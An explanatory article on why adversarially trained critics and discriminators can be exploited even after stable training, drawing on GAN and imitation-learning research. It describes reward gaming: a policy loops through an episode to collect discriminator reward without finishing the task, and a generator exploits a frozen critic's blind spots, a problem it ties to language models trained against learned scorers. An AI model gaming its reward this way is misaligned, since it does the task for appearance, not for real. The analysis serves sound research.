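# Why stably trained adversarial critics can still be exploited

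## What is the difference between a stable critic and one that resists exploitation?

Adversarial training is a family of machine-learning methods in which two neural networks learn together. The generator produces outputs such as images, sentences or the movements of a robot arm. The critic learns from examples how to score those outputs, and each update to the generator changes its parameters to raise the score. This means nobody has to write down what makes an image look real or a movement skilful. However, two networks that keep changing in response to each other may never settle, and much of the research on these methods has gone into making them settle. Settling does not ensure that the critic scores correctly, so a critic from a settled run can still give high scores to outputs that do not deserve them.

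### The adversarial objective

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN. Its critic is a discriminator, a network that learns to tell real examples from generated ones. Given an input x, the discriminator D outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that x is real. The generator G turns a vector of random noise z into an output G(z). Both networks work on the same quantity:

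V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average runs over real examples and the second over generated ones. Updates to D raise V by moving its scores toward 1 on real examples and toward 0 on generated ones. Updates to G lower V by producing outputs that D scores closer to 1. Co-training means alternating these updates, each against the current version of the other network. Goodfellow and colleagues took one step on D for each step on G, because training D to completion every round would take too much computation and would overfit a finite dataset.

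They also showed that the best discriminator against a fixed generator is D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + g(x)), where p is the probability density of the real data and g that of the generator's outputs. The game ends when the generator reproduces the data exactly, so that p equals g and D outputs ½ everywhere. They note in the proof that the discriminator does not need to be defined outside the inputs that real data or the generator can produce. The objective V has no term for other inputs, so it does not determine their scores.

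The same game can train a policy, which is what a generator is called when it chooses actions. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number for each step, and for many tasks no one knows how to write a good one. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, took the reward from a discriminator instead. Their method, GAIL, shows the discriminator pairs of states and actions from an expert and from the policy, and the discriminator then serves as a "local cost function" for the policy. Ho and Ermon give the policy's behaviour the high label and have the policy minimize log D. Later work often turns the labels round, so that D is high for the expert. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, for example, use the reward

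R(s) = −log(1 − D(s))

A state that the discriminator rates at even odds (D = 0.5) earns a reward of 0.69, and one rated at 0.99 earns 4.6. Researchers still evaluate the method. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents the same objective and cautions that adversarial objectives may alter both stability and sensitivity to perturbations.

### Oscillation, collapse and the methods against them

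*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) gives the smallest example of oscillation. All the real data sit at the number 0, the generator outputs a single number θ, and the discriminator is a straight line with slope ψ. While θ is above 0, the line tilts increasingly in favour of lower numbers, and θ falls. The tilt is steepest when θ reaches 0, so θ overshoots and the line has to tilt back the other way. With infinitely small steps, θ² + ψ² stays constant, so the pair circles the solution for ever.

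In mode collapse, the generator's outputs shrink to a few prototypes, each perhaps convincing, and lose the variety of the real data. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that this can happen when a generator trains too long against a discriminator that has stopped updating. Whole training runs can also collapse. Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, describe large image models, called BigGANs, whose discriminator loss drifts towards zero and then jumps sharply as training collapses. They had to stop training early, and for the runs that collapsed they reported scores from checkpoints saved just before the jump.

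Training is stable when losses and parameters settle instead of oscillating, diverging or collapsing. A stabilizer is any method added to achieve this, and most limit how steeply the critic's score can change. The usual measure of steepness is the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in output per unit change in input. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017) made this constant central to critic training in *Wasserstein GAN*. Their critic outputs an unbounded score instead of a probability, and it maximizes the difference between the average scores of real and generated examples, subject to a bound on its Lipschitz constant. If the bound is 1 and the critic is perfect, that difference equals the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to move one distribution onto the other. They enforced the bound by clipping the network's weights to a small range, though they called this a "clearly terrible"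 way to do it.

Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, replaced the clipping with a gradient penalty, and the result goes by the name WGAN-GP. The critic's loss gains the term

λ · E[(‖∇D(x̂)‖ − 1)²], with λ = 10

Here ‖∇D‖ is the local steepness of the score, and x̂ is a random point on the straight line between a real example and a generated one. The R1 penalty of Mescheder and colleagues is simpler:

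(γ/2) · E[‖∇D(x)‖²], averaged over real examples

R1 pushes the critic's slope at real data towards 0, so a generator that already matches the real data gets no further push. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025) gives this as the reason why R1 and R2, the same penalty on generated examples, stop the oscillation while WGAN-GP does not. WGAN-GP pushes the slope towards 1 even after the generator matches the real data.

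*Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues, 2018) divides each of the critic's weight matrices W by σ(W), the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. With common activation functions, this keeps the critic's Lipschitz constant at 1 or below for every input, whereas a gradient penalty acts only at the points it samples. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) leaves the critic's form unchanged and gives the critic and generator separate learning rates. The critic's rate is usually higher, so that it can adapt to the current generator before the generator changes much.

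These formulas constrain slopes and speeds, but none of them includes a measure of true quality. Even a slope bound that holds everywhere does not determine which inputs get high scores.

### Stability and exploitability

Stability belongs to a path. It describes the sequence of parameter values through which two learners pass, and whether that sequence comes to rest. Exploitability belongs to a scoring function and a search. Let s(x) be the critic's score for an output x, q(x) its true quality on the same scale, and A the set of outputs that some search can reach. The quantity of interest is then

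gap = max over x in A of [s(x) − q(x)]

In practice, score and quality rarely share a scale, so the working test is whether they rise together. A critic is exploitable when optimizing against it raises its score without raising true quality. The gap also depends on the search A. A few small changes to an ordinary image reach far fewer of the critic's possible inputs than a long run of reinforcement learning does, so a claim that a critic resists exploitation means little unless it specifies the search.

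How well a critic resists exploitation depends heavily on whether it is still being trained. A frozen critic is one whose parameters no longer change while something optimizes against it. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the optimal generator for a fixed discriminator puts all its outputs on the points with the highest scores. High average accuracy is then little protection, because enough search will find the critic's highest-scoring input, even if that is the only one in a million it gets wrong. Co-training tends to correct such an error. Once the generator moves to an overrated output, that output appears in the critic's next batch with the label "generated", and its score falls. However, this corrects errors only on the kinds of outputs the generator produces during training.

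Training can be completely stable and still leave a large gap between the critic's score and true quality. Suppose that outputs are points on a number line, all the real data is at 0, and the generator has reached 0 as well. The critic's score there is 0 with slope 0, which is the resting point that R1 favours. At x = 10 the same critic outputs 5, left over from its random starting parameters, though outputs near 10 are worthless. No real or generated example is near 10, so no gradient changes that score, and both loss curves are flat. The region around 10 is a blind spot, a set of inputs that the critic scores wrongly and that a generator could reach. If the critic were frozen, a search of the whole line for the highest score would return 10. Training can also be unstable without any gap. Even if the critic's score equalled true quality everywhere, a generator with too high a learning rate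 would bounce around the maximum.

In imitation learning, an agent can exploit a critic even when the critic judges every step correctly. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) notes that the reward −log(1 − D) is never negative, so it cannot represent a task that the agent should finish as fast as possible, and an agent can keep collecting reward without attempting the task. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) illustrates this with an "oracle discriminator" that gives a reward of R whenever the agent does what the expert would do in that state, and 0 otherwise. As an illustration that ignores discounting, suppose the expert finishes in 20 steps and so collects 20R. A policy that loops for 200 steps and acts like the expert on every second one collects 100R and never finishes. Capping the reward, a common precaution against instability,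 limits the reward per step but does not remove the incentive to keep going.

### Three ways for a score to be wrong

A critic memorizes when it recognizes particular training examples instead of what real examples have in common. This can be tested with held-out data, which are real examples the critic was not trained on. A critic that memorizes will score them much like fakes, as Brock and colleagues found with their BigGAN discriminators. Its direct error is to score good new outputs too low, which favours outputs close to the training set.

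An adversarial input is one found by a search that the critic gives a score it does not deserve. The search may change an ordinary output slightly or move far away from it. Held-out data do not test for adversarial inputs, because real examples were not found by searching for the critic's mistakes. A critic could score every held-out example correctly and still be wrong about inputs very similar to them.

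Reliance on irrelevant features is a different problem, because the critic has learned something that does separate its two classes. Suppose that every expert demonstration took place under brighter light than the policy's own attempts. Brightness then identifies the expert, even in held-out demonstrations from the same session, so the critic generalizes but still misjudges skill. Żołna and colleagues argue that this gets worse as the policy improves. Once the policy moves much like the expert, the discriminator can no longer tell them apart by their movements and has to rely on whatever differences remain. They add that generic regularization cannot stop a discriminator from using a systematic visual difference, and may intensify the problem if the irrelevant feature is easier to learn. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) describes a possible result,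 in which the policy converges to a part of the state space that may not correspond to meaningful behaviour.

### Why a calm loss curve is so persuasive

Plotting the training losses takes no extra work, but assessing true quality usually requires human judgment, a separate measurement or a known reward. People often train a critic because they don't have a known reward. The losses are also computed from the critic's own scores, so the generator's loss improves when the critic overrates an output.

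Researchers also had a good reason to start trusting the loss curves, because the Wasserstein critic's loss fell as the generated images improved. In a standard GAN, Arjovsky and colleagues found, the discriminator's estimate of the distance to the real data often stayed constant or rose while the images got better. They reported using the Wasserstein critic's loss to check their experiments "repeatedly and without failure", but did not offer it as a way to rank models, because its scale depends on the critic. One of their plots also shows that a steady loss can accompany failed training. With simple networks and very high learning rates, training failed, and both the loss and the poor samples stayed constant.

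The critic's loss also stops tracking sample quality when the critic overfits. Gulrajani and colleagues trained large Wasserstein GANs on only 1,000 images of handwritten digits, and the critic's losses on training and validation images drifted apart. At that point, they wrote, "all bets are off" about the loss as a guide to sample quality. Measures that don't depend on the critic are a better guide. The most familiar is the Fréchet Inception Distance, introduced by Heusel and colleagues, which compares statistics of generated and real images. However, it evaluates only the images the generator makes now, so it does not test what other images the critic would score highly.

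### Keeping the generator or relying on the critic

People who train a GAN to make pictures normally keep the generator and throw the discriminator away. Brock and colleagues defend the discriminator's memorization by saying that its role "is not explicitly to generalize" but to give the generator a useful learning signal. That defence is fair if the pictures are good and varied. Blind spots that the generator never reached are also harmless, since nobody will optimize against that discriminator again.

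A discriminator's reliance on irrelevant features can do more harm in imitation learning than in image generation, although GAIL also keeps the policy and not the discriminator. An image generator controls every pixel that the discriminator receives, but a policy, as Żołna and colleagues observe, cannot change the overall brightness or the initial conditions. If the score depends on these, the reward gives the policy little information about how to act. This can harm the policy during training, even without a later search against the discriminator.

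Resistance to exploitation matters most when the critic is used after the training run that produced it. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to learn a reward in one environment and optimize it afresh in another with different dynamics, so they built a discriminator that contains a separate reward function. They rejected GAIL's discriminator because at the optimum it outputs 0.5 for every state and action, so completely successful co-training would leave a score that favours no behaviour over any other. A real discriminator stops short of that point, and the new policy is optimized against whatever differences in score remain. That policy starts from different behaviour and may reach states and actions the old one never did, where the frozen critic receives no further examples to correct its scores. The same problem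 arises when a language model trains against a fixed learned scorer of its answers.

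## What does a proof that training converges say about the critic?

A proof of convergence is stronger evidence of stability than a loss curve, because it covers every run that meets its assumptions rather than just one. Researchers have proved convergence for several of the stabilizers described above. The best-known proofs do not determine the critic's scores for most possible inputs. The two-parameter game of Mescheder and colleagues, which can be solved by hand, shows why.

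### The Dirac-GAN worked through

Mescheder and colleagues call their game the Dirac-GAN, after the Dirac distribution, which puts all its probability on a single point. With all the real data at 0, let t be the generator's output and w the slope of the critic's line, so that an input x gets the score c(x) = w·x. The version with linear losses, as in a Wasserstein GAN, is the easiest to follow. The generator's updates raise its own score, w·t. The critic's updates raise the real data's score minus the generator's, which is 0 − w·t, less a penalty of (g/2)·w² on the slope. A straight line has the same slope everywhere, so R1 and R2 both reduce to this one term. With very small steps, the two parameters change at the rates

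t′ = w

w′ = −t − g·w

Both rates are zero only at t = 0, w = 0, where the generator matches the data and the critic is flat. Whether training gets there depends on the eigenvalues of this pair of equations, which are −g/2 ± √(g²/4 − 1). A negative real part means the distance from that point shrinks, and an imaginary part means t and w rotate around it.

Without a penalty (g = 0), the eigenvalues are +i and −i, so the parameters rotate around the solution without getting closer to it. A run that starts at t = 1, w = 0 follows t = cos s and w = −sin s, where s is training time, and returns to its starting point every 6.28 units. Real training takes finite steps, which can move the parameters further from the solution. If both networks update at the same time with learning rate h, each step multiplies the distance from the solution by √(1 + h²), so at h = 0.1 the distance grows by 64 percent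 in 100 steps. Alternating updates avoid this growth, but Mescheder and colleagues found that training still cycles around the solution. Giving the two networks separate learning rates did not help either.

With g = 1, the eigenvalues are −0.5 ± 0.87i, and the pair spirals inwards. Each full turn takes about 7.3 units of time and cuts the distance to the equilibrium by more than 97 percent. At g = 2 the rotation disappears. A much stronger penalty slows training, because at g = 10 one eigenvalue is only −0.1.

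The spiral ends with a perfect generator and a critic that scores every input 0. Nobody can exploit this critic, because no search can raise its score. But we also can't learn anything from its scores, since it gives x = 100 the same score as the real data.

Actual runs stop a little before the limit. A run with g = 1 that starts at t = −1, w = 0 has overshot slightly after about 3.1 units of time, with the generator at t = 0.14 and w down to 0.1. A critic frozen at that moment gives the real data a score of 0, the generator's current output 0.014, and x = 100 a score of 10. Its Lipschitz constant is only 0.1, a tenth of the usual bound for a Wasserstein critic. If co-training had continued, the slope would have changed sign before the generator got past 0.17. With the critic frozen, the same update rule keeps t′ at 0.1, so the generator passes 100 after about 1,000 units of time, and its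 score rises all the way. Stopping later only makes the slope gentler. At w = 0.001 the generator has to reach 10,000 to score 10, but the output farthest from the data still scores highest.

### What the convergence theorems assume

A neural network can represent far more functions than a straight line can, so general theorems need more assumptions. Nagarajan and Kolter (2017), in *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable*, assume an equilibrium at which the generator reproduces the data exactly and the discriminator outputs 0 on the data's support, the set of inputs that real data can take. (Their discriminator outputs an unbounded number, and 0 corresponds to a probability of ½.) They also assume that the loss is curved at 0, which excludes the linear loss of a Wasserstein GAN. Finally, they assume that small departures from equilibrium measurably change the objective and that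 every generator close to the equilibrium has the same support as the data. Under these conditions, training that starts close enough to the equilibrium converges to it exponentially fast.

Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that this result covers only what happens near an equilibrium, does not show that one exists, and allows bad equilibria elsewhere. They also prove a version for generators that cannot reproduce the data, in which the discriminator must be linear in its parameters and output 0 on both real and generated examples. Training can then settle while the two distributions still differ, because the discriminator cannot tell them apart.

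The same-support assumption fails for the Dirac-GAN, where a generator at t = 0.01 shares no output with data at 0. It probably also fails for photographs, which fill only a thin part of the space of possible pixel values. Mescheder and colleagues proved local convergence without this assumption, for training with R1 or R2. They assume instead that at equilibrium the discriminator is 0 throughout some neighbourhood of the data. This is realistic, because on two-dimensional test problems they found that R1 and R2 led to discriminators that were 0 around the data, while unpenalized training and WGAN-GP did not.

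Their theorem guarantees convergence to a set of discriminators, since many settings of a network's parameters are equally good. A discriminator D belongs to the set if

E[D(x)² + ‖∇D(x)‖²] = 0, averaged over real examples

Membership therefore depends on the discriminator's value and slope at real data and on nothing else. A small change to the Dirac-GAN shows how much this leaves open. Let the critic be

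c(x) = w·x + v·max(0, x − 5)

The added term is 0 for every x up to 5. If the generator starts at t = 1 with w = 0, it never comes near 5, so v affects neither the losses nor the penalty. Training runs exactly as before, and v keeps its random starting value. The converged critic gives x = 100 a score of 95 if v started at 1, and −95 if v started at −1. Both critics belong to the set, as does one with v = 1,000.

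In a real network, the same weights affect scores both near the data and far from it, so training does change distant scores. Weight decay, which shrinks all parameters slightly at each step, would also pull v towards 0. But these are side effects, and the theorem would still hold if they raised the distant scores.

### R3GAN

*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* applies this theory to a modern image generator called R3GAN. Its loss is relativistic, meaning it depends on the difference between the scores of a generated image and a real one. The paper proves that training with this loss and either R1 or R2 converges locally. The assumptions follow Mescheder and colleagues with one change: near the data, the critic at equilibrium may equal any constant C instead of 0. Only differences between scores enter the loss, so training does not fix the level of the score on real data. This is harmless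 for image generation, but it could matter a great deal in imitation learning, because adding a constant to each step's reward can bring back the incentive to prolong an episode.

The theorem covers only local convergence, and an experiment in the same paper shows how restrictive that is. Each image in the StackedMNIST dataset combines three handwritten digits, giving 1,000 equally common combinations. Although R1 alone is sufficient for the theorem, training with R1 alone diverged early with both the relativistic and the standard loss. Varying the penalty strength from 0.1 to 100 did not help. In each failed run, the discriminator's gradient exploded on generated images. The paper's explanation is that early training is far from equilibrium, and that a penalty on real images then has little effect on how the discriminator behaves on generated ones. So penalizing the discriminator's slope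 at real images failed to control it even on the generated images it was being trained on.

Adding R2 made training stable with both losses, but the generator still produced only 693 of the 1,000 combinations with the standard loss, while it produced all 1,000 with the relativistic loss. So a stable run can miss almost a third of the combinations. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* attributes the difference to the relativistic loss, which in effect places a decision boundary around each real example instead of a single boundary between all the real examples and all the fakes.

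The theory has changed little since then. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, gives two ways to ensure local convergence: adding noise to the training samples and using a penalty to push the critic's slopes towards zero.

### Bounds that hold everywhere

A slope limit that holds everywhere, such as that of spectral normalization, ties together the scores of any two points, as Pinto and Birmpa (2026), in *Lipschitz-Constrained Discriminators in Generative Modeling*, set out:

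|φ(x) − φ(y)| ≤ L·|x − y|

Here φ is the discriminator and L its Lipschitz constant. The limit stops the discriminator from giving unrelated scores to images that are close to real ones, but it allows large differences in score between distant images. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 numbers. If each lies between 0 and 1, then every image has another at a distance of at least 221. A critic with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can score that other image 221 points higher, whatever it looks like. On the scale of a standard discriminator, 5 points is enough to go from even odds to 99 percent certainty that an image is real.

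Pinto and Birmpa suggest that L could start small, while generated and real data are far apart, and grow as the generator improves. They have not shown that this schedule works efficiently. It could well suit the generator, but a critic kept from the end of training would have the loosest bound.

Gradient penalties guarantee less than this. They constrain the critic only at sampled points, and *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* (2025) notes that the constraint is soft even there. *How does Lipschitz Regularization Influence GAN Training?* (Qin, Mitra and Wonka, 2018) calls the limited coverage a major problem.

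Training a discriminator against adversarial inputs does not necessarily close the gap. In *Don't Let Your Discriminator Be Fooled*, Zhou and Krähenbühl (2019) penalized discriminators whose output changed under small, deliberately chosen perturbations of a generated image. This improved the generated images, lowering a standard GAN's Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better) from 34.3 to 24.1 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They also proved that a robust discriminator makes the generator's objective smooth. The proof requires robustness only to small changes, and only on average over the generator's outputs. The objective can therefore be smooth even if the discriminator makes large errors on individual outputs and gives arbitrary scores to images the generator does not make.

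### Stability that depends on a moving critic

The Dirac-GAN's generator diverged as soon as its critic stopped moving. In *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019) examined whether ordinary GANs also depend on a moving critic. Training is usually described as ending at a Nash equilibrium, where neither network can improve its own loss while the other stays fixed, but it can also come to rest at other points. Berard and colleagues construct a game in which, with the critic's parameter held at 0, the generator lowers its loss by d²/2 whenever it moves a distance d along one direction. This gain has no limit, so the generator would keep moving away if the critic stayed fixed. But when the generator starts to move, the critic's parameter changes too, and the direction that lowered the generator's loss now raises it.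 They compare this to a ball on a saddle, which rolls off if the saddle is still but stays in the middle if the saddle rotates fast enough.

They then trained two types of GAN on artificial data, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and training again settled at points that were stable for the two networks together but were saddles of the generator's loss. *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* (2020) also describes a "plethora" of such points.

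If the critic is frozen at a saddle, some small change to the generator improves its score, so further optimization can raise the score from the first step. This result is local, so it doesn't establish how far the score could rise or whether the images would get worse along the way. Because their generators performed very well at these points, Berard and colleagues argue that reaching a Nash equilibrium may matter less than people expected.

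### How few examples can satisfy a discriminator

The theorems above mostly assume that the generator matches the data at equilibrium. A discriminator of limited size cannot verify that match. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge et al., 2017) showed that a generator that produces only a limited number of examples can still fool every discriminator with a given number of parameters.

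If we draw m real examples at random, a fixed discriminator's average score on them will be close to its average on all real data, and the chance of an error larger than ε falls exponentially as m·ε² grows. The number of meaningfully different discriminators with p parameters is roughly exponential in p. So when m is about p/ε², up to constant and logarithmic factors, the sample average is probably accurate for all of them at once. A generator that outputs only those m examples then gets the same average score as the real data, to within ε, from every one of these discriminators. Training the discriminator on more real data does not help, because the limit comes from its size.

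Arora and colleagues also describe how such a game can end. If a generator can produce any single output, a mixture of about p/ε² generators is approximately in equilibrium with a discriminator that outputs ½ for every input, whether it is a photograph or random static.

For a network with a million parameters and ε = 0.1, p/ε² is 100 million examples, hundreds of times more than many training sets contain, so the number is not very alarming for large networks. The theorem shows that the training objective allows a generator to miss variety, but it does not show that real GANs miss much.

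Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, tested this with the birthday paradox. Among 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is above one half, even though there are 365 possible days. Similarly, if a generator draws evenly from N distinct images, a batch of about √N is likely to contain a duplicate. Arora and Zhang generated a batch, used a program to pick out the 20 most similar pairs, and checked those pairs by eye for images that a person would call the same. Squaring the batch size at which duplicates turn up half the time gives an estimate of N.

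| Generator | Images | Batch with a duplicate half the time | Implied number of distinct images | Size of dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | Faces | about 400 | 160,000 | over 200,000 |
| ALI | Faces | about 1,000 | 1 million | over 200,000 |
| Stacked GAN | Cars | 50 | 2,500 | 6,000 |
| Stacked GAN | Cats | 100 | 10,000 | 6,000 |
| Stacked GAN | Birds | 500 | 250,000 | 6,000 |

DCGAN is an early convolutional GAN, and ALI is a GAN variant that also learns to map images back to the generator's noise vectors. Even a million faces is few compared with the variety of human faces. The training images closest to the duplicates looked clearly different from them, so the generators had not simply copied their training data. In a rough test, Arora and Zhang also trained DCGANs with discriminators of increasing size, and the number of distinct faces grew almost in proportion before levelling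 off. This fits the theory, in which a generator needs more variety to fool a larger discriminator.

The test has weaknesses. A generator that produces one image 10 percent of the time will show duplicates in a batch of 20, however varied the rest of its output is, although that repetition is also a fault. The test also depends on human judgment and does not work on blurry images. On bedroom photographs the results were inconclusive, since the most similar pairs were mostly corrupted images, and 43 of 900 samples had the same noise pattern. Reported results can also mislead. *High Diversity Attribute Guided Face Generation with GANs* (2018) used automatic face matching and reported diversity of three times the size of its training set, against 0.8 times for DCGAN. But its training set had only 20,000 images, so the estimate is 60,000 faces, fewer than DCGAN's 160,000.

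When a generator produces too little variety, each face may still deserve its high score, so the discriminator's failure to detect the missing variety is somewhat different from a blind spot. But a narrow generator also gives the discriminator fewer kinds of output to learn from, and so fewer chances to correct its scores. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) adds that discriminators trained with the original GAN loss tend to concentrate on regions where fakes lie close to real data and to ignore the rest.

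### If only the generator matters

For people who keep only the generator, however, convergence to the data is the right goal, and a discriminator that ends up flat near the data has served its purpose. *On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) recommended a milder gradient penalty partly because it gave smooth convergence and "well-behaved critic scores" during training, which was also sensible given that goal.

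R3GAN strongly supports the reply. On a standard set of face photographs, it reached a Fréchet Inception Distance of 2.75, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2, an earlier and more complicated GAN. The final version also produced all 1,000 combinations in StackedMNIST, while StyleGAN2 produced 940. Its stability let the researchers discard a long list of tricks and use a more modern network. Others have since used R3GAN for tasks where the goal is the images themselves. *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) chose it to generate images of embryos, citing its stability and diversity.

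The reply does require separate evidence of variety, since the standard loss with R1 and R2 was just as stable on StackedMNIST but missed 307 combinations. Researchers can collect that evidence from the generator's outputs alone, as they did for R3GAN by measuring image quality, counting combinations and estimating how much of the real data the generator covers. These measurements do not depend on how the critic scores any other image, so in the extended Dirac-GAN they would be the same for v = 1 and v = 1,000.

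## Do stabilized discriminators learn what real data look like, or memorize it?

The easiest way to check whether a discriminator has memorized its training images is to test it on held-out images. Three groups of researchers did this with stabilized discriminators between 2017 and 2020, and all of the discriminators scored held-out images differently from training images.

### Wasserstein critics trained on 1,000 digits

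Gulrajani and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, for the 1,000-digit experiment described earlier. They plotted the negative of the critic's loss, which estimates the Wasserstein distance between generated and real digits, for both the training digits and validation digits the critic had never seen. If the critic had learned the general look of a digit, the two estimates would have stayed close.

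With the gradient penalty, the estimated distance rose slowly on the training digits but fell on the validation digits. The critic got better at telling the 1,000 digits it was trained on from generated ones, while it scored new digits more and more like generated ones. Anyone who saw only the validation curve might have concluded that the generator was still improving.

Gulrajani and colleagues trained one version of the network with the gradient penalty and one with weight clipping, both of which limit the critic's slope. The paper calls these networks "unregularized", presumably because they lacked further measures such as dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. The experiment shows that neither the gradient penalty nor weight clipping prevents memorization when data are this scarce. Because both versions had a stabilizer, it can't show whether a gradient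 penalty increases or reduces memorization compared with no constraint.

This is less surprising than it may seem, because a critic can memorize perfectly within a slope limit. Take

c(x) = −(distance from x to the nearest training image)

Moving x by one unit changes this distance by at most one unit, so the Lipschitz constant is 1. Every training image scores 0. A new, well-formed digit and a scribble at the same distance from the training set both score minus that distance. R1 doesn't rule out memorization either. If we square the distance in the formula, the slope at every training image becomes 0. In practice, R1 penalizes the slope only at training images, so this critic's penalty would be 0.

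### BigGAN and the price of stability

Brock and colleagues ran a similar test on a far larger scale. They trained their BigGANs on ImageNet, about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and used spectral normalization in every discriminator. They suspected memorization because the discriminator's loss drifted towards zero before each collapse. To check, they took discriminators from runs that had not collapsed and measured the share of real photographs each one classified as real. The share was consistently above 98 percent for training images, but for ImageNet's validation images it was between 50 and 55 percent, "regardless of regularization strategy".

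The strategies in question were attempts to stop the collapses. Brock and colleagues tried R1, dropout and two penalties on the size or alignment of the discriminator's weights. Each made training stable if it was strong enough, and each made the images worse. They measured the damage with the Inception Score, which is high when an image classifier confidently assigns each generated image to a category and the images cover many categories. Some of their results at a resolution of 128 by 128 pixels were:

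| Added constraint on the discriminator | Did training collapse? | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond spectral normalization | Yes, after about 165,000 steps | about 99 |
| R1, strength 1 | No | 20 percent lower |
| R1, strength 10 | No | 45 percent lower (55 at best) |
| Dropout of 20 percent in the last feature layer | No | 70 at best |

The lowest R1 strength that prevented sudden collapse was 1, and even that reduced the score by a fifth. Brock and colleagues chose to constrain the discriminator less and accept an eventual collapse.

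The paper doesn't break down the held-out results by strategy, so readers can't tell whether a strong R1 penalty, for example, raised the share from 50 to 55 percent. But no strategy raised it above 55. The constraints that stabilized training, at a large loss in performance, did little or nothing to help the discriminator recognize new photographs.

Brock and colleagues also suggested that memorization could itself cause instability. Their loss gives no gradient for an image that the discriminator already classifies correctly with enough confidence. Once the discriminator has memorized almost all the training images, only generated images still produce gradients, and these push its scores down. Eventually it misclassifies many real images at once and receives a sudden large correction. This would explain the spikes they observed in its weight matrices. However, the remedies that follow from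 this idea didn't work. A smaller discriminator made training worse, as did dropout, and requiring more confidence before the gradient vanishes did not prevent collapse.

A discriminator can memorize images in this sense without storing them. The discriminator for 128-pixel images had 88 million parameters, or about 70 per training image, while each image consists of 49,152 numbers. So few parameters could not reproduce the photographs, but recognizing them takes much less information.

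### StyleGAN2 on fewer and fewer faces

In the most informative of these experiments, Karras, Aittala and colleagues varied the amount of data by training StyleGAN2 on random subsets of FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 face photographs (*Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, 2020). They chose StyleGAN2 over BigGAN because its results varied little from run to run, whereas about half of their BigGAN runs failed to converge. Their baseline already included R1, at a strength they had chosen through an extensive search.

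Training began the same way for every subset, but the Fréchet Inception Distance eventually started to rise, and it rose earlier when there were fewer images. The baseline's lowest distance was 3.71 with all 140,000 images (the faces and their mirror images), 12.31 with 30,000, 30.74 with 10,000, and 100.16 with 1,000. Karras and colleagues always measured the distance to the full dataset, so a generator could not get a perfect result by copying its own subset.

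They also recorded the discriminator's scores throughout training. The scores for real and generated faces overlapped at first, then drifted apart as the discriminator grew more confident. The images began to deteriorate at about the point where the scores stopped overlapping. Meanwhile, the discriminator scored held-out faces more and more like generated ones.

Karras and colleagues turned this observation into a measure of overfitting:

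r_v = (mean training score − mean held-out score) / (mean training score − mean generated score)

An r_v of 0 means the discriminator scores held-out images like training images, and an r_v of 1 means it scores them like generated ones. Suppose the mean scores are 2.0 for training images, −1.4 for held-out images and −2.0 for generated images. Then r_v is (2.0 + 1.4) / (2.0 + 2.0) = 3.4 / 4.0 = 0.85, so the mean held-out score lies 85 percent of the way from the mean training score to the mean generated score. Adding a constant to all the scores, or doubling them, leaves r_v unchanged, which is useful because different discriminators use very different scales.

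Holding back images leaves fewer for training, which matters when there are only a few thousand, so Karras and colleagues used a substitute, r_t, for most of their experiments. It is the average sign of the training scores, with +1 for a positive score and −1 for a negative one, so a value of 0.6 means that 80 percent of the training images score above zero. This measure worked well for controlling their training runs, but it is weaker evidence of memorization than r_v. A discriminator that gave every real face a positive score, including faces it had never seen, would have an r_t of 1 and could have an r_v of 0.

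Memorization also changed what the generator could learn. Karras and colleagues plotted the gradients that reached the generator and found that they became "very simplistic" as training went on. The discriminator came to depend on a handful of features, so the generator could produce images that made no sense in other respects without lowering their scores. This happened while the discriminator was still being updated. It connects memorization directly to exploitation, although the evidence is a few example plots, not a count of features.

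Karras and colleagues then compared ways of preventing the problem. They built each method on top of their baseline, searched for its best settings and averaged the Fréchet Inception Distance over three runs:

| Method | 2,000 images | 10,000 images | 140,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline with R1 | 78.80 | 30.73 | 3.66 |
| WGAN-GP | 79.19 | 35.68 | 6.54 |
| Spectral normalization | 88.71 | 38.58 | 4.60 |
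| Adaptive dropout | 67.23 | 23.33 | 4.16 |
| Adaptive augmentation | 16.49 | 8.29 | 3.88 |

Neither WGAN-GP nor spectral normalization improved on the baseline at any dataset size. The comparison is slightly unfair to WGAN-GP, which was so unstable in this set-up that Karras and colleagues had to lower its learning rate considerably. They also applied spectral normalization only to the discriminator's main layers. The scores in the table measure the generator's images, so they are only indirect evidence of how much each discriminator memorized. But a stabilizer that prevented memorization should have helped most with the smallest datasets, and these two did not help there. Shrinking the discriminator didn't prevent overfitting either, and it usually made the images worse.

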